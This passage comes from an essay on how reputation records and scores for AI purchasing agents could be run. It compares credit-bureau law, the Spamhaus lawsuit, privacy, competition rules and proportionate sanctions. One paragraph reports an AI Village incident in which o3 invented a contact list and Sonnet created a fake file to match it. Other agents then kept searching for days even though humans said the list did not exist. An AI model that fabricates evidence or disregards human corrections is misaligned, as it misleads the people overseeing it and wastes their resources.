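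If the provider also processes payments, it loses fees whenever it suspends a busy agent, and it could treat agents that pay through other networks as unproven. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa launched a new version of its wallet for AI agents in November. Verifying an agent through its payment credentials is different from scoring its conduct, but a company that did both would have this conflict of interest.

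A provider has the most direct power when it controls access to websites. A supplier can ignore a low score if it has good reasons to trust the agent. But if a network company blocked the agent before it reached the supplier's website, the supplier might never learn that it had lost an order.

### One error and fifty refusals

If all fifty suppliers act on a common score, the purchasing agent's operator can lose all of them over a false accusation that would otherwise have lost it only one. The risk depends on how many accusations the suppliers require before acting.

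Suppose each of an operator's fifty suppliers has a 1% chance per year of wrongly accusing its honest agent. If suppliers don't share accusations, the operator loses 1% of its suppliers a year on average. If a single accusation makes all fifty refuse the agent, the operator has a 39% chance of losing every supplier within a year. Waiting for accusations from two suppliers reduces this to 9%, and waiting for three reduces it to 1.4%. However, a real fraudster would then have two or three victims before the other suppliers acted.

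These figures assume that suppliers make mistakes independently, but a shared error can create what looks like evidence for it. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. This is another reason for a registry to show how many separate incidents a score is based on.

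Deliberate false reports can also overwhelm a system suddenly. In Chard's simulations, agents that gave every honest agent the lowest rating caused almost no false alarms while they were a minority. As their numbers approached those of the honest raters, the system flagged nearly all the honest agents, a failure that would have been hard to predict from its earlier accuracy.

Ordinary mistakes are common even in a mature system. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, studied 1,001 people chosen to match the public in demographics and credit scores. With help from a study associate, they checked 2,968 credit reports, about three each. The FTC encouraged them to dispute any errors that could affect their credit. FICO, which develops a widely used US credit score, rescored the reports containing possible errors, and the researchers compared the original reports with the ones issued after the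 disputes. Mann and Hurh (2013), in *FTC Releases Fifth Interim Report on Credit Report Accuracy*, and the FTC's own summary give these results:

| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially material error | 26% |
| A bureau changed at least one report after a dispute | 20% |
| Credit score changed | 13% |
| Errors might have affected access to credit or its terms | 5% |
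| Score changed by more than 100 points | 0.4% |

The main confirmed errors concerned customers' accounts and debts in collection, according to Orrick (2013). The study probably missed many errors in people's favour, because people had little reason to dispute them. It may also have counted some correct entries as errors, since a bureau can delete an entry if the lender fails to confirm it.

If agent records were equally unreliable, harmful errors could easily outnumber bad agents. If 100 of 10,000 agents were bad, a 5% error rate would affect 495 of the honest ones.

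### What a lawsuit can repair

Spamhaus, a British non-profit, put the internet addresses of e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, on its list of known spammers. e360 sued for defamation and interference with its business. According to Judge Hamilton (2011) in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, Spamhaus responded to the lawsuit but then stopped defending itself, so e360 won by default. The trial court awarded e360 $11,715,000 based on a sworn statement from e360's owner. In 2007, an appeals court upheld the default judgment but set aside the damages and the order against Spamhaus (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007).

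e360 then had to prove its losses. It missed deadlines, and its claim rose to $135 million before falling to $122 million and finally $30 million. The trial judge awarded $27,002. In 2011 the appeals court reduced this to $3, because e360 had shown how much revenue it lost but not how much profit. By then the company no longer existed. Since Spamhaus had defaulted, the courts never tested whether the listing was justified.

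Spamhaus published its list for free without recording who used it, so the court thought its staff were unlikely to know how many of e360's emails the listing had stopped. A score provider could log every lookup, which would help a wrongly accused operator find the suppliers that had turned it away. Hamilton also observed that Spamhaus did not block any email itself, but a provider that blocked agents before they reached a website could not make that defence.

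### Rights to see and challenge a score

People can usually correct a credit file without suing. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, they can see what a bureau holds about them. A business that refuses someone because of a report must tell them and name the bureau. If the person disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. Most negative entries other than bankruptcies expire after seven years.

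Similar rules for agents would keep the false refund claims on record, because the supplier has signed delivery slips. The provider might have to remove the complaint about an invented rival price unless the rival confirmed it. But an operator that earned 100 a month and lost all its business during a 30-day investigation would lose about 100 even if it won the dispute. The provider could mark the entry as disputed and give it less weight until the investigation ended, although dishonest operators would then have a reason to dispute every complaint.

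The Act protects consumers, which it defines as individuals, so it gives no rights to an AI agent or to a company that operates one. A private user may have some protection if a provider's report concerns the user's own character or reputation and a business uses it to decide, for example, whether to give the user credit. It is less clear whether a report that someone's shopping agent makes false claims is a report about that person. This matters for Experian's scheme, which links each scored agent to a verified human.

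EU law gives people rights over some scores as well as the underlying records. A person in Germany who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation, because the bureau would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to.

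The GDPR allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards permits them. When a provider relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. On the day of the scoring judgment, the Court also ruled that SCHUFA could not keep records of people's release from debt after the public insolvency register had deleted them. The German register deleted these records after six months, but SCHUFA had kept them for three years. In a 2025 case about a phone contract costing about €10 a month, the Court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data affected the result.

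The GDPR protects living people, including sole traders, but not companies or AI agents. Its rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, such as refusing a mortgage, and probably don't cover refusing a small order for pencils. If an agent's record identifies its user, that person can still ask to see the record and have errors corrected.

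The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act. A score for an agent's conduct would probably fall outside the creditworthiness category unless a lender used it to assess the user.

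A company whose agent has a wrong score must therefore rely mainly on its contract with the provider, if it has one, or on claims such as defamation. Anyone setting up a registry could give operators a contractual right to see and dispute their records. Without that right, businesses whose income depends on the score could have fewer rights over their records than consumers have over their credit records.

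### What an agent's record reveals about its user

Looking up an agent's score can reveal private information about its user even when nobody files a report. If a user's agent approaches a divorce lawyer, a fertility clinic and a letting agency in the same week, and each checks the agent's score, the score provider learns about all three visits. When the user is a company, the lookup record may show which suppliers it uses and how much it buys, which would interest its competitors.

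A provider could tell a supplier only what it needs to know, such as whether the agent has any proven payment fraud. It could also let the agent use a different name at each site, without revealing which names belong together. Suppliers would then have trouble tracking the user, but the provider would still have the full record, which could be stolen. In 2017, hackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax.

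Deleting lookup records after a few days would reduce this danger, but it would also destroy the evidence that a wrongly accused operator needs to prove its losses. As a compromise, the provider could give the operator a copy of the records before deleting its own.

### Sharing reports without a boycott

Many of the suppliers that share a record will be competitors, and competition law limits what they can agree on. US law generally lets competitors share facts about customers. In 1925, the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to tell one another which customers had overdue accounts, because the companies had not agreed on how to treat those customers. But an agreement to refuse a customer is a group boycott, which courts can condemn without examining its effects in detail if the group has enough market power.

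In a 2006 case about a Spanish credit register, the EU Court of Justice ruled that such registers do not generally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the data does not identify the lenders, and all lenders can join on equal terms. A registry of agents would meet the last two conditions more easily than the first, because a few companies dominate some of the markets in which agents work.

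The fifty suppliers would face less legal risk if they shared reports and each decided for itself what to do. A rule that every member must refuse agents with scores below 0.7 would be much riskier. But sharing reports could have the same effect as that rule if all fifty used software with a default threshold of 0.7 and nobody changed it.

Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents. A common technical standard can save merchants a lot of trouble, but if the companies also agreed on which agents could pay, an excluded operator would have few alternatives. Legal uncertainty can cause the opposite problem by delaying a justified response. Reid and colleagues list unclear legal cover as an obstacle to stopping agents across several platforms in an emergency.

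### Should one breach follow an agent for ever?

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether an agent that has broken a contract, perhaps by accident, should be permanently blacklisted. They leave the question open because economic theory supports both answers. Long records help sustain cooperation, but erasing them can sometimes benefit customers who deal with an agent only briefly, and can stop business from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories. Hadfield and Koh also ask which records should be hard to fake or erase, and whether agents should be able to trade them.

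A permanent ban after one report would eventually exclude almost every honest agent. At the earlier rate of one mistaken report per 5,000 jobs, an honest agent has a 63% chance of receiving at least one in its first 5,000 jobs and a 98% chance in its first 20,000. Experienced agents would disappear from the market, leaving suppliers to choose among newcomers.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes more proportionate sanctions in its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry ties every agent to a legally responsible person or company, and agents report breaches they see other agents commit. Once a report is verified, each counterparty restricts what the offender may do, in proportion to the breach, and lifts the restrictions after a remedy. Contracts can also require notice and time to remedy the breach before an agent loses all its authority.

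Blycha and colleagues take the idea of restored standing from an anthropologist's account of the BaMbuti of the Ituri forest in central Africa. A hunter named Cephu put his net in front of everyone else's to catch the game they were driving. The others took back the meat, refused him a seat and laughed at him, but that night he joined their singing and belonged to the group again. Critics say the anthropologist idealised the BaMbuti, and Blycha and colleagues use the story only to illustrate the structure of the sanction.

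In the purchasing case, the agent might lose the right to automatic refunds but still be able to place orders. An unauthorised $1 million transfer would justify stopping it altogether. Restoring the agent's standing as soon as the operator repaid the money would be too lenient. If suppliers caught one false claim in ten and the operator had to repay only that one, the operator would keep nine-tenths of the gains. Repayment also doesn't correct a misaligned model. The agent should regain its standing only when the operator has paid a sufficient penalty and fixed the cause.

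AULA remains largely untested. Blycha and colleagues leave the detailed rules for remedies and reinstatement to a later paper, and propose simulations to estimate how often agents would file false or collusive reports. A wrongful restriction could make an honest operator break its contracts, so they would let the parties agree in advance on how far restrictions can go.

### Four ways to run the record

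A regulated bureau, several competing providers, a public registry and a decentralised ledger would each have different weaknesses:

| Who keeps the record | Correcting errors | Privacy | Resistance to capture | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated bureau | One place to complain, with legal deadlines | One breach can expose everyone | Depends on the regulator and on the bureau's other businesses | Staff for disputes and compliance |
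| Competing providers | Some errors stay in one file, but operators may have to dispute several | More copies of the data | Suppliers can switch, but operators may shop for good scores | Duplicated work and smaller records |
| Public registry | Can offer appeal to a tribunal or court | Can hide names from the public, but not from the registrar | No need for profit, but open to political pressure | Public money or registration fees |
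| Decentralised ledger | Anyone can add a correction, but nobody can delete the original | Entries are usually public and permanent | No single host can rewrite it, but fake reviewers can fill it | Cheap entries, expensive checking |

AULA is closest to a public registry. Its public entries would contain no names, prices or contract terms, and people could search by agent but not by owner. Separate operators would hold the full records and owe duties of accuracy and confidentiality to a court or regulator. The registrar would know who owned each agent and could refuse new registrations from someone whose earlier agents had lost their authority, which would make identity laundering much harder. The registrar would also have great power over access to markets. Blycha and colleagues want businesses to admit only registered agents, so a wrongful refusal could shut an agent's operator out of most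 of the economy.

A ledger offers the best protection against a dishonest record-keeper, as the experiment in the simulated town suggested. It is much weaker against dishonest reporters, as Xiong and colleagues found with ERC-8004. Permanent public entries about people would also be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's rights to correction and deletion.

Separating the record from the score is probably best. A regulated or public body could hold verified reports and settle disputes, while competing companies calculated scores from them. US consumer credit already works partly like this, since FICO calculates scores from files the bureaus hold. With a shared record, each correction would reach every score, and suppliers could leave a biased scorer without losing access to the data. The body would still be a single point of failure for privacy, and somebody would have to pay for its investigations.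 Most of the payments Ramji and colleagues tracked were too small to justify careful review, so the body would have to reserve human review for serious accusations and decisions that threaten an operator's whole business.
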